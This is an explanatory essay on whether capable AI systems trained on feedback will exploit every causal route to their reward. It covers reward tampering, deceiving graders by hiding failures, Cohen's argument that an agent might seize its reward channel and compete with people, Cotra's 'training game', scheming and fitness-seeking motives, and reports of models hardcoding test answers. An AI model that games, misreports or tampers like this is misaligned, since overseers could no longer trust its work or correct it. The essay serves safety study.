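# Whether capable AI systems trained on feedback will use every causal path to their objective

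## How feedback trains a system, and what the system can learn about the feedback

Developers train many AI systems on feedback. The system does something, a person or a program grades it, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that well-graded behaviour becomes more likely. The designers want good work, but the algorithm adjusts the system based only on the grade. That grade results from a series of causes, and the system's behaviour can influence several of them. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, argue that a capable enough system will come to understand those causes and act on whichever of them raises its grade most. In their argument, the system doesn't need to be hostile to its designers or have any goal beyond the one training gave it. Other researchers dispute almost every step of this argument.

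### From behaviour to weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, and training changes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, divides training into stages. During pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, from which it learns general knowledge. During post-training, they refine the model for use, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones.

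*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts with no knowledge of its task. It measures the room temperature and turns the heater on or off, at first at random. Its reward, the number that training uses to adjust it, is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Over many rounds of trial and error, its policy, the rule that maps temperatures to actions, becomes sensible.

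Nobody can write down a simple reward for a helpful answer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the built-in reward with a human overseer, who compared two short stretches of behaviour and picked the better one. Developers of language models usually collect human comparisons, train a second network (the reward model) to predict them, and use that network to score the system's answers. For InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT largely followed, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, developers can reward whatever passes the check.

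Lambert writes the usual objective for language models as maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y the response, r the reward, π the policy in training and π_ref the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one, and β sets the price of drifting. The policy that solves this exactly takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two reports, and one of them scores a single point higher. With β at 0.5, the solved policy writes the higher-scoring report e², or about seven, times as often as the other. How the report came by its extra point makes no difference to the calculation.

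### Intention, reward and trained objective

What the designers intend, what the reward measures and what the trained system pursues can all differ. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe an example from the boat-racing game Coast Runners in *Specification gaming* (2020). The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to go in circles hitting the same blocks. Learned rewards can also diverge from what designers intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new Atari player. The reward model's estimate of the player's performance kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

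The gap between the reward and the trained objective gets less attention. The trained objective is whatever outcome the system actually selects its actions to bring about. Even if the reward is correct, the system can learn something else from it, because the reward was too sparse or the system never explored the better behaviour. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues use "misgeneralisation" to mean extrapolating correct feedback in an unintended way.

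The trained objective is the hardest of the three to establish. Designers can state their intention and read the reward from a log, but they have to infer the objective from behaviour, and behaviour in training usually fits several possible objectives. A system whose reports always score well might be pursuing accuracy, approval, or the score itself. It might also have a bundle of habits that happen to score well, without pursuing any single outcome.

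### The feedback chain

Suppose a company asks an assistant for a report comparing three suppliers of office heating. A manager reads the report and scores it from 1 to 10, and the developer later trains the assistant on such scores. The feedback chain runs from the assistant's action to the change in its weights.

| Link | In this case | A way to raise the score there |
|---|---|---|
| Action and its effects | The assistant researches and writes; the comparison is more or less accurate | Do better work: check the prices, redo the sums |
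| Evidence | The text, charts and references that the manager sees | Make the work look better: more charts, a more confident tone |
| Judgment | The manager's opinion of the report | Mislead the manager: invent a reference, hide a failed search |
| Reward | A number in a database | Alter the number |
| Weight update | The algorithm adjusts the assistant | Influence which scored reports enter training |

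All but the last of these moves can put the same 9 in the database, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish them. Researchers have encountered several of them in practice. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgments to grasp a ball, that learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball. Further down the chain, a flaw in Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which an agent could in theory use to raise its own score directly.

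The actions available to a system determine how much of the feedback process it can influence. Lambert notes that in the standard set-up for training on human ratings, each prompt comes from a fixed dataset and the response does not determine the next prompt. The system can then influence its feedback only through the text of its response. An assistant that runs programs and edits files has many more ways to do so, since the tests, the logs and perhaps the score itself may be on a machine it can use.

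### Gaming, tampering and "reward hacking"

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a task or test in a way its designers did not intend. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the designers of a block-stacking task rewarded a robot arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The reward process worked as built, whereas reward tampering changes that process or its inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function (its code, or the feedback that trains it) from tampering with the information the function receives about the world. The paper excludes specification gaming from its definition of reward tampering.

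In the heating report, extra charts are gaming and an edited score is tampering. The invented reference is harder to classify, because every report, honest or not, is an input to the manager's judgment. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* counts an agent's behavior as input tampering when it gives the reward function the same input that the desired outcome would have produced. By that test, the invented reference is tampering, and so is the hovering robot hand, which Krakovna and colleagues classify as gaming. The distinction matters in practice because a more accurate reward model can fix gaming, whereas tampering calls for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback.

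"Reward hacking" has covered both specification gaming and reward tampering since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the term a very wide scope. Its examples include a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes and a game-playing agent that alters the sensor counting its score. The paper grouped them because, from the agent's point of view, a bug in the reward function is simply how the environment works, and exploiting it is "a valid strategy like any other". Usage has since varied. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* kept reward hacking as the general term for gaming and tampering. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as part of the gaming problem, because any specification has a physical form, in a computer or in someone's head, which an agent in the real world might change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) equates reward hacking with specification gaming,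 then divides it into flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, with a fuzzy boundary between them.

Language models added a further ambiguity, because they can cheat on a task that a user types in long after training. In *steve2152's Shortform*, a thread of short notes opened in 2019, Byrnes objects to calling this reward hacking, since no reward is on offer when OpenAI's model o3 edits a customer's unit tests instead of fixing the code. Flawed rewards in training may have taught o3 to cheat, but a cheat-proof training process might also have done so by making it ruthless about results. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates exploiting a misspecified training reward from "task gaming", and points out that each can occur without the other. For example, a model can learn flattery from a flawed reward without cheating on any stated task. Observing a system cheat is therefore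 not enough to establish what its training rewarded.

### Habits, plans and world models

A system can act on a link in the causal chain without representing that link. Suppose past managers gave high scores to reports with many charts. Training strengthens whatever produced the charts, so the assistant keeps producing them, even if it has no representation of managers.

A planning system reaches the same result by using a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines this broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system uses such a model to predict the results of candidate actions and compares them. Model-free methods learn the policy directly from experience, without an explicit model. If the company replaced the manager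 with an engineer who reruns every calculation, a model-free system would keep adding charts until further training gradually removed the habit. A planner that knew about the change and predicted the engineer's reaction would check its sums in the next report. It could also find a way to get a high score that no one had ever rewarded.

The training method does not determine which kind of system it produces. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without an explicit world model. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Simple classifiers could decode from the network's internal activity where it was going to push each box, and the researchers could steer its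 behaviour by altering those internal plans. This is good evidence that planning can emerge without being built in, although the network's environment was a grid of 64 squares with no grader in it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves more broadly that an agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Language models can also learn such knowledge from their pre-training text, which Zhu observes is full of events, actions and consequences. That text includes descriptions of people being graded and impressing their graders.

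### Reading a causal diagram

Researchers study these incentives with causal influence diagrams. A square marks a decision, a diamond marks the utility (the quantity the agent is trying to maximise), and circles mark chance nodes, which are all the other variables. Solid arrows show causal influence, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The recommendation is the decision and fitness is the utility. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, solid arrows run from activity to step count, from activity to fitness, and from recommendation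 to fitness. A dotted arrow from step count to recommendation marks the information the system uses. The system could gain by influencing variables that lie on a path of solid arrows from the recommendation to fitness. More activity might well improve the user's fitness, but no arrow leads from the recommendation to activity, so the system cannot improve fitness by changing activity.

For the heating report, with the score as utility, one causal path runs writing → accuracy → manager's judgment → score, and another runs writing → polish → manager's judgment → score. If the assistant can edit the database, a third runs directly from its action to the score. Accuracy, polish and the manager's judgment all lie on a path from decision to objective, so each may carry an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the agent could gain by influencing it. The incentive is only possible because an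 arrow marks a possible dependence, and this manager might ignore polish altogether. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues state explicitly that a diagram can rule out such an incentive but can never establish that one is present. Their formal results also take the agent's objective as given. Whoever draws the diagram chooses what goes in the diamond, and the results don't establish whether training would produce a system with that objective.

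### The argument in four premises

Put in these terms, the argument needs four premises:

1. The trained system pursues something tied to its feedback, such as the grader's approval or the reward itself.
2. It models how that feedback arises.
3. Causal paths to the feedback exist that the designers did not intend.
4. Some of those paths pay better than the intended one, after allowing for effort and the risk of getting caught.

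If all four premises hold and the system plans well, it will take an unintended path because that path scores higher, which is the same reason it would otherwise have done honest work. The premises do not show that it will use every path, because a planner has no reason to take one that adds nothing to its score. That stronger claim has to be established separately for each path.

A system is tied to its feedback most directly through reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because of beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is one kind of fitness-seeking, a wider family of motives centred on doing well in training, evaluation or selection. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, denies that training tends to produce such motives, arguing that reward shapes a system's behaviour without becoming its goal. Researchers who worry about scheming, in which a system hides misaligned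 aims during training so it can pursue them later, expect a scheming system to seek a good score too, but only to keep those aims hidden.

The argument would fail at a different step for a system that runs on reinforced habits, because such a system has no model of its feedback to plan with. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested deliberately training a system so that it cannot understand how its reward is produced. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues instead redesign the agent's objective so that tampering is no longer a way to achieve it. This protection is meant to hold however capable the agent becomes.

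People who trust better grading can accept that unintended paths exist but deny that taking them earns more reward. If an engineer reruns the calculations, padding earns nothing extra, and if the score is stored securely, it is hard to alter. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* said that improving the reward model could in principle solve gaming, but described whether this could work in practice as "arguably one of the biggest open questions".

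## The case that a planner pursuing reward will act on the reward process

An idealised planner always picks the option with the highest expected score, so better grading works on it if honest work then has the highest expected score. Researchers who argue that AI systems will tamper with their rewards usually start from such a planner because they can derive its behaviour from its objective and world model, without guessing at its habits.

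### How a better world model changes the choice

Suppose the assistant in the heating example can prepare its report in two ways. Careful work succeeds 80% of the time, and its failures are visible, such as a missing price or a sum that doesn't add up. Polished work succeeds only 50% of the time, but its confident prose hides the failures. The manager catches a hidden failure with probability c. An accepted report scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0.

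A planner that equates score with quality expects 0.8 from careful work and 0.5 from polished work, so it works carefully. Now give the same planner an accurate model of the manager. Careful work still earns 0.8. Polished work earns a point when it succeeds, and also when it fails and the manager misses the failure:

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − c) = 1 − 0.5c

This is more than 0.8 whenever c is below 0.4. If the manager catches one hidden failure in five (c = 0.2), the planner switches to polished work because that raises its expected score from 0.8 to 0.9. Its rate of real success falls from 80% to 50%, and four in ten of its reports are now failures that the manager accepted.

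These two planners differ only in their world models. A third planner also models the manager, but its objective is to make the report correct. Comparing it with the others shows how much a planner's behavior depends on its objective.

| Planner (with c = 0.2) | Value it expects from careful work | Value it expects from polished work | Choice | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises score, equates score with quality | 0.8 | 0.5 | Careful | 80% |
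| Maximises score, models the manager | 0.8 | 0.9 | Polished | 50% |
| Maximises real success, models the manager | 0.8 | 0.5 | Careful | 80% |

Knowing how the manager can go wrong does no harm in the last row, because a fooled manager is worth nothing to that planner.

The threshold of 0.4 depends on the scoring and on how often careful work succeeds. If the manager also deducts a point for each hidden failure that comes to light, polished work scores 1 − c and beats careful work only when c is below 0.2. Without that deduction, if careful work improves until it succeeds 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.1. Greater capability could therefore favour either approach. It makes careful work better, which narrows the advantage of hiding failures, but it may also make failures easier to hide, which lowers c, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

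### Which variables an agent could gain by influencing

In the example, polish raises the agent's reward because it changes how visible the failures are. *Agent Incentives* (2021) formally defines the instrumental control incentive, which covers such cases. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains it with a thought experiment in which the agent's decision has two copies. One copy affects the world only through a given variable, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable.

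In the report example, the first copy affects only how visible the failures are. If it is switched to "careful" while the second copy stays at "polished", the report is still polished but its failures are easy to see. Its expected score is then 0.5 instead of 0.9, so the incentive works through the visibility of failures.

*Agent Incentives* also proves that the path test for causal diagrams is sound and complete. Whatever numbers go into the diagram, there is an incentive only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Any diagram with such a path has an incentive for at least some numbers.

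The path must run from the agent's decision to the variable and from the variable to the utility. The earlier paper with the calorie example, by Everitt and colleagues, studied a looser notion, the "intervention incentive", which roughly requires only the second half. It picks out what an agent would benefit from controlling if it could, such as the user's physical activity, which the calorie system cannot influence. Likewise, the assistant would score better under a lenient manager, but the path is complete only if the assistant can influence who grades its reports, for example because the company lets it schedule the managers' shifts.

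The criterion does not measure strength. The diagram for the heating report is the same whether the manager catches 20% of hidden failures or 90%, but the planner that models the manager chooses polish at 20% and careful work at 90%. The criterion also covers only a single agent making a single decision, and it can miss things when another part of the system adapts. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions and the critic scores each one by predicting its reward. The actor's objective is the critic's score, which depends directly on the action, so no path to that objective runs through the state of the world. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the world to get that reward.

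### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

The idea that an agent might act on its own reward signal is older than these diagrams. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard credits Ring and Orseau with formalising it in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box" in the environment that would let an agent alter its own observations and rewards. Many researchers call such behaviour wireheading. The name recalls experiments from the 1950s in which rats kept pressing a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and forgot to eat and sleep.

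Everitt and colleagues used two small grid worlds to illustrate the two kinds of reward tampering: tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. In both worlds, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds, and the designers want it to move diamonds into a goal area.

In the first world, two adjustable numbers determine the reward:

reward = (diamond number × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock number × rocks in the goal area)

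The designers intend the diamond number to be +1 and the rock number to be −1. The numbers start the wrong way round, but visiting the user's square corrects them. Two other squares flip the numbers whenever the agent steps on them. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the intended and faulty functions both give a reward of 0, but setting both numbers to +1 gives a reward of 2. An optimal reward-maximiser therefore sets both numbers to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. This is reward-function tampering. Here it includes avoiding the user, because the designers were relying on the user to correct the function.

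In the causal diagram, an agent's action can affect its reward by changing the state of the world, which is the intended path, or by changing the reward function, which is the tampering path. Everitt and colleagues note that tampering offers the agent no advantage if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

Under this definition, an action counts as tampering only if the designers have marked part of the environment as the reward function and stated how it is supposed to change. The usual mathematical description of an environment doesn't distinguish a square that flips a reward number from any other square. The planner can find the higher-scoring route without a concept of tampering.

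In the second world, the reward function is correct but depends on a camera that shows only four squares. The function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to the view by visiting a certain square, as if taping a small picture to the lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The causal path is action → relation between world and observation → observation → reward.

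Input tampering, unlike function tampering, can deprive the agent of information it may need to act. If the agent sees through the same camera as the reward function, covering the lens blinds the agent too. Everitt and colleagues point out that this problem disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate observations. For example, an assistant that writes reports for a manager can hand over a misleading report and keep accurate notes for itself.

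### A perfect judge behind a camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that even a perfect judge would not be enough, although a manager who caught every hidden failure would eliminate the polished-work problem. Cohen explains the argument at length in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box always displays an accurate score, from 0 to 1, for how good the world is. To train an agent on that score, the designers still have to deliver it. They point a camera at the box, run software that reads the digits, and pass the result to the agent as its reward.

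The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. One hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is far from the agent's own computation. Another, the proximal model, is that reward equals the number the camera records. An agent that believed the distal model would try to improve the world, while one that believed the proximal model would try to control what is in front of the camera.

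Both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has ever received, because the camera has always been looking at the box. More experience of the same kind will not separate them unless someone makes the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter suggest that the agent could put a sheet of paper bearing another number between the box and the camera. It would then receive the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. This result is guaranteed, because reward reaches the agent only through the camera. In their paper, Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent may decide that sending the reward is what satisfied its designers, and that "no observation can refute that".

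The designers could run the experiment themselves during training by holding up sheets of paper and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the proximal model would still fit if it were amended so that reward equals what the camera sees *unless someone presses the button*. This makes the model more complicated, and Cohen is interested in whether designers could add enough complications to keep an agent from considering it.

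Even an unlikely hypothesis can be worth testing for an agent that plans far ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gives the proximal model a probability of just 1%, and that it gets a reward of 0.8 per step for improving the world but would get 1 with full control of the camera. To run the test, it gives up one step's reward, 0.8. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, for every step that remains, so the test is worthwhile with more than 400 steps left but not with five.

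### The six assumptions

Cohen sets out six assumptions in the interview. Four lead the agent to test the proximal model and adopt it. The other two concern whether the agent could then secure its signal against interference.

The argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points, test the guess, and use the answer in the remaining rounds. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen adds that if people can think of a possible explanation for the rewards, a very advanced agent should think of it too. This is plausible for a system that has to keep learning what is wanted as it works. The argument also requires the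 system to keep receiving reward, or some other evidence about its goal, while it acts. Many AI models receive no reward after deployment. Cohen responds that such agents will be of limited use in some settings.

The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty and understand the value of information. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce such planning, but he doesn't treat it as certain, because he has designed an agent that lacks it. That agent judges each option by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. It would avoid novel actions such as experimenting with its own reward signal.

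The most demanding assumption is that, before any test, the agent does not find the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen gives a case where this fails. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game and rewards me when it registers a win". A rational chess program would spend no time on the second. Cohen argues that this difference shrinks for an agent whose work already requires it to understand computers, cameras and the people who use them, because the proximal hypothesis then adds little complexity to its world model. That makes the hypothesis available to a trained system but doesn't determine how much weight the system would give it. Two systems with the same knowledge could start from very different expectations, depending on how training shaped them.

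The agent must also be able to test without giving up much reward. Cohen considers this very likely, because a brilliant agent can usually devise such an experiment. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards is an exception, since any experiment takes up a large share of the time it cares about. The risk of discovery may be a bigger obstacle than Cohen allows. Using the numbers above, suppose that with probability q people notice the test and switch the agent off for good. The expected loss is about 0.8q for every remaining step, against an expected gain of 0.002, so the test is worth running only if q is below about 0.25%. A longer future doesn't help, because it increases the loss and the gain in the same proportion. The agent would need an experiment that nobody notices or one that looks like ordinary work.

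Cohen's last two assumptions are that an agent with a rich enough set of actions has some way to take over the world, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat weaker opponents if winning is possible. Cohen and colleagues need both for their most alarming conclusion, that the agent would compete with people for energy to protect its reward signal. The first is a strong assumption, and whether it holds depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. It would probably fail in an arrangement Cohen describes, where the agent and its operator are sealed in together until the task ends.

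An agent can care about the signal rather than the world without either of these last two assumptions, but they affect when it would act on that preference. When asked about agents that are advanced but not overwhelmingly so, Cohen doubted that the argument would apply, because people would shut down an agent that did anything that looked bad, and it would lose its future reward. On this view, a far-sighted reward-maximiser might leave the camera alone until it could defend its control of the camera. The planner in the polished-work example has no reason to wait, because it only needs a manager who misses enough failures, and each accepted report looks like a success.

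### From an ideal planner to a trained system

Like the formal results on causal diagrams, these arguments do not establish whether training produces a planner with the objective they assume. The researchers who made them have responded to this objection in quite different ways.

Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimises its reward signal. They describe their focus as "solely on outer alignment", meaning whether the training process rewards the right thing, and leave aside inner alignment, the separate problem of whether the trained model pursues that reward. They do consider whether an advanced learner could find ways to tamper. Since people can see how the known exploits raise reward, they argue, there is no principled reason why a future system designed to maximise reward could not see this too. They add that it might not need advanced causal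 reasoning to tamper, since competence often comes before comprehension. This argument is a good answer to doubts about ability, but it assumes that the system pursues reward. Their model also assumes an agent that learns while it acts in the environment that computes its reward. They expect many of the results to carry over to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they left the details for later work.

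When the interviewer raised Turner's argument that reward is not what trained systems optimise, Cohen suggested dropping the word "reward" altogether. He argued that an agent that takes on unfamiliar tasks needs some observation that it treats as evidence about its goal, such as the score on a screen or a user typing "perfect, that's great". Any such observation arrives through a physical channel that the agent could interfere with.

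The reply extends the argument to systems that have never represented a training reward, but it doesn't show that they would interfere. The planner in the last row of the table wants real success, and for it too, an accepted report is evidence about its goal. If that planner ran the experiment with the sheet of paper, it would conclude that cameras are easy to fool and trust this one less. The experiment would lead an agent to pursue the signal only if the agent was already trying to maximise whatever it received.

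Cohen would describe that planner differently, as an agent with an enormous built-in bias towards the distal model. To Cohen, "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" mean the same thing. If so, the dispute about what trained systems want becomes a dispute about the assumption on starting beliefs, specifically how strong a bias training creates. Cohen gives two reasons to expect a weak one. First, it would take tremendous evidence to believe that a system could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. Second, an agent that commits itself to one explanation of its past rewards, when others fit equally well, will do badly when circumstances change. For example, an agent that always found a star at the right of the screen and learned to go right will fail when the star moves. A more open-minded agent would try both going right and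 going to the star, and see which earned reward.

That second reason supports open-mindedness about the task more than about the signal. An assistant will do poor work if it never considers whether a client wants a table or a chart, but it can do excellent work without ever considering that the client might want a particular number to appear in a database.

The interviewer also pointed out that natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet most people don't make that their aim. Cohen answered that evolution is slow, and acts on a trait only through the lives of real people who have it. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted human motives to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a learned model of the world could instead train an agent on imagined situations, including ones where an old stand-in for reward no longer works. This difference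 is real, but it applies only to systems that train on imagined situations. The usual method for language models scores responses that the model has actually written, so a language model can also keep a stand-in for reward that never fails in training.

Experiments on small agents also suggest caution in predicting a trained system's behavior from an ideal planner's. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents on two tasks with a "satiation" reward that reflected how well the agent's needs were met. The total return from this signal was provably capped, and solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked, but the agents relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. They tampered more than an ideal planner would have, contrary to a common reading of the planner argument in which trained systems tamper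 less because they fall short of the ideal. Two simple tasks are thin evidence about larger systems, and nine of the study's pre-registered hypotheses failed, which led the researchers to revise their claims.

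## The case that ordinary training selects for systems that pursue their score

The arguments about ideal planners assume an agent that already wants a high score. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), gave a reason to expect ordinary training to produce a system that behaves like one. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and graders make mistakes, so a system that predicts what its graders will reward should earn more than one that does what they intended.

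### One model, many tasks and fallible graders

Cotra makes the argument through a story about a company, Magma, which wants its model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video, and then to imitate people at work. It then uses reinforcement learning on a wide mix of tasks, from maths puzzles and strategy games to software, factual questions and business advice. People judge the results, though for some tasks they defer to an automatic measure such as a game score. Cotra calls this recipe "human feedback on diverse tasks" and points out that developers were already using all of its ingredients. Alex is larger than the models of 2022 and trains on a wider range of harder tasks.

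Memorised tricks are not enough for such a wide range of training tasks. A network that only has to predict wedding announcements can memorise them, but one that has to predict every kind of text accurately has to learn deeper principles, including some intuitive psychology. Magma also trains Alex to make creative plans, because it wants a scientist that can solve new problems.

Cotra argues that a system with these abilities would understand its own training, which she calls situational awareness. This awareness comes in degrees. A dog can understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and a student of English literature may know how a professor's politics affect essay marks. Cotra expects Alex to understand its position in more detail than the student does. A model can learn from its ratings what raters look for and what they miss, and a model that can do machine learning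 research has to know how developers produce rewards.

Alex can therefore predict some of its graders' errors. When graders believe something false, Alex gets more reward by agreeing with them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have lost reward for explaining that the Earth goes round the Sun. Graders also respond to charm and signs of hard work, and they undervalue certain harms. A model that manages a supply chain could score well by improving the chain's day-to-day efficiency, which people notice, while leaving it exposed to a rare and very expensive shortage.

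In all these cases the intended answer and the best-scoring answer differ, and training strengthens the best-scoring one. Cotra concludes that training would push Alex to make its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma's researchers, while knowingly disregarding their intentions whenever those conflict with reward. She calls this "playing the training game". It differs from much specification gaming because the system knows what its designers intend. The boat that went in circles in Coast Runners didn't need to know what its designers wanted. Playing the training game can also look like exemplary conduct, because a system that expects its graders to catch a lie will tell the truth.

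Magma could hire more thoughtful raters, ask Alex to justify its choices, or set up artificial temptations and penalise Alex for giving in. Cotra expects such measures to make Alex behave well in day-to-day situations, as far as anyone at Magma can tell. But they also change which behaviour scores best, so Alex gains by exploiting the errors that thoughtful raters make and by working out which temptations are artificial.

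Cotra argues that honest obedience can at best score as well as playing the training game. A system that plays the game is honest when honesty scores best and dishonest when it can tell that dishonesty would score higher. The two strategies tie only if the training data contains no cases of the second kind, and even then the reward would not favour honesty.

This comparison assumes that the system predicts its graders well. Suppose that exploiting an error gains one point when the grader misses it and loses four when the grader notices. The system then gains on average only if the grader misses more than 80% of the errors it exploits, and a system that predicts less accurately than this would score better by being honest. Cotra's argument is therefore much stronger for a very capable model than for a mediocre one.

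### Motives that would produce the same behaviour

Playing the training game is a behaviour that could come from various motives. Cotra thought it very plausible that Alex would end up with complicated motives that do not derive simply from reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts the possible motives by their place in a causal chain. The chain runs from a motive to actions, then to reward, then to changes in the weights, and then to influence over how the system behaves once developers deploy it. A motive is "fit" if the behaviour it causes leads the selection process to keep that motive.

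Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment, or something just before it in the causal chain, such as reward. Schemers pursue a later outcome that they can reach only by first gaining that influence. A system can also score well through what Redwood calls a kludge, a collection of narrower drives, none aimed at selection, that together produce fit behaviour.

Redwood describes three main kinds of fitness-seeker.

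| What the system pursues | When its choices would stand out |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | It takes a large reward now even if developers will withdraw the model for it |
| Strong reinforcement of its current action | It favours that action when the rest of the episode would benefit from another |
| Being deployed | It gives up reward to remain the model that developers choose |

An episode here means a set of actions that share a reward. If the heating assistant receives one grade for writing its report and a separate grade for later checking it, the writing and the checking belong to different episodes.

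The second kind is easiest to understand from the way training treats a single action. In basic reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens an action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has a return equal to that reward, so a system that pursues reward on the episode behaves the same as one that pursues return on the action.

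Total reward and discounted return can favor different actions when rewards arrive at several steps. Suppose the manager grades the assistant's search for suppliers as well as its finished report, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. A quick search earns 5 and leads to a report worth 4. A thorough search earns only 2 but leads to a report worth 8. The thorough search has the higher total, 10 against 9, but the quick search has the higher return, 7 against 6. Training would therefore strengthen the quick search, and with it a motive concerned only with the current action.

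Selection can favour a desire to be deployed even more than a desire for reward, because developers also choose between models on grounds other than reward. They run tests after training and may retrain or discard a model that does something alarming. A system that wants to be deployed will try to do well in both training and those tests. Redwood also notes that common training methods limit how far one update can change an action's probability, usually to around 20%, so beyond some point extra reward gives a motive no more influence over the system's later behaviour.

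All of these motives can produce nearly the same behaviour on the training data, so the reward doesn't favour any one of them. Redwood therefore asks which motive a network is likely to learn when several score equally well. A single goal that applies everywhere gets strengthened in many more situations than a narrow one. For example, training would strengthen a liking for charts only when charts help, but would strengthen a desire for approval on almost every task.

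Scheming is also a single goal, but it requires more reasoning. A schemer has to work out that a good score serves its long-term aim, and be ready to stop pursuing the score when it no longer does. If that readiness never affects behaviour during training, training does nothing to maintain it. Redwood suggests that this readiness might atrophy, leaving a system that pursues the score for its own sake. The conjecture is reasonable but depends on how networks store and lose unused reasoning, which the causal chain leaves open. Redwood calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise.

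Fitness-seekers should also adapt quickly when a grader changes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains that such a system mainly has to update its beliefs about what earns reward, and can then work out the new best behaviour. It might need only a few bad grades to stop using charts, or none if it trusts a description of the new grading in its instructions, whereas a system that uses charts out of habit would need many. Redwood presents this as useful to developers, who could redirect such a system easily. Adapting quickly would also give fitness-seeking an advantage during training wherever developers keep changing tasks and graders.

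The same essay reports that current systems routinely write the expected answers to tests into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work. Redwood describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, and argues that the trend could eventually contribute to people losing control of AI. Each of these behaviours could instead be a habit that training rewarded, and distinguishing such habits from fitness-seeking requires experiments that change what a system believes about its grading.

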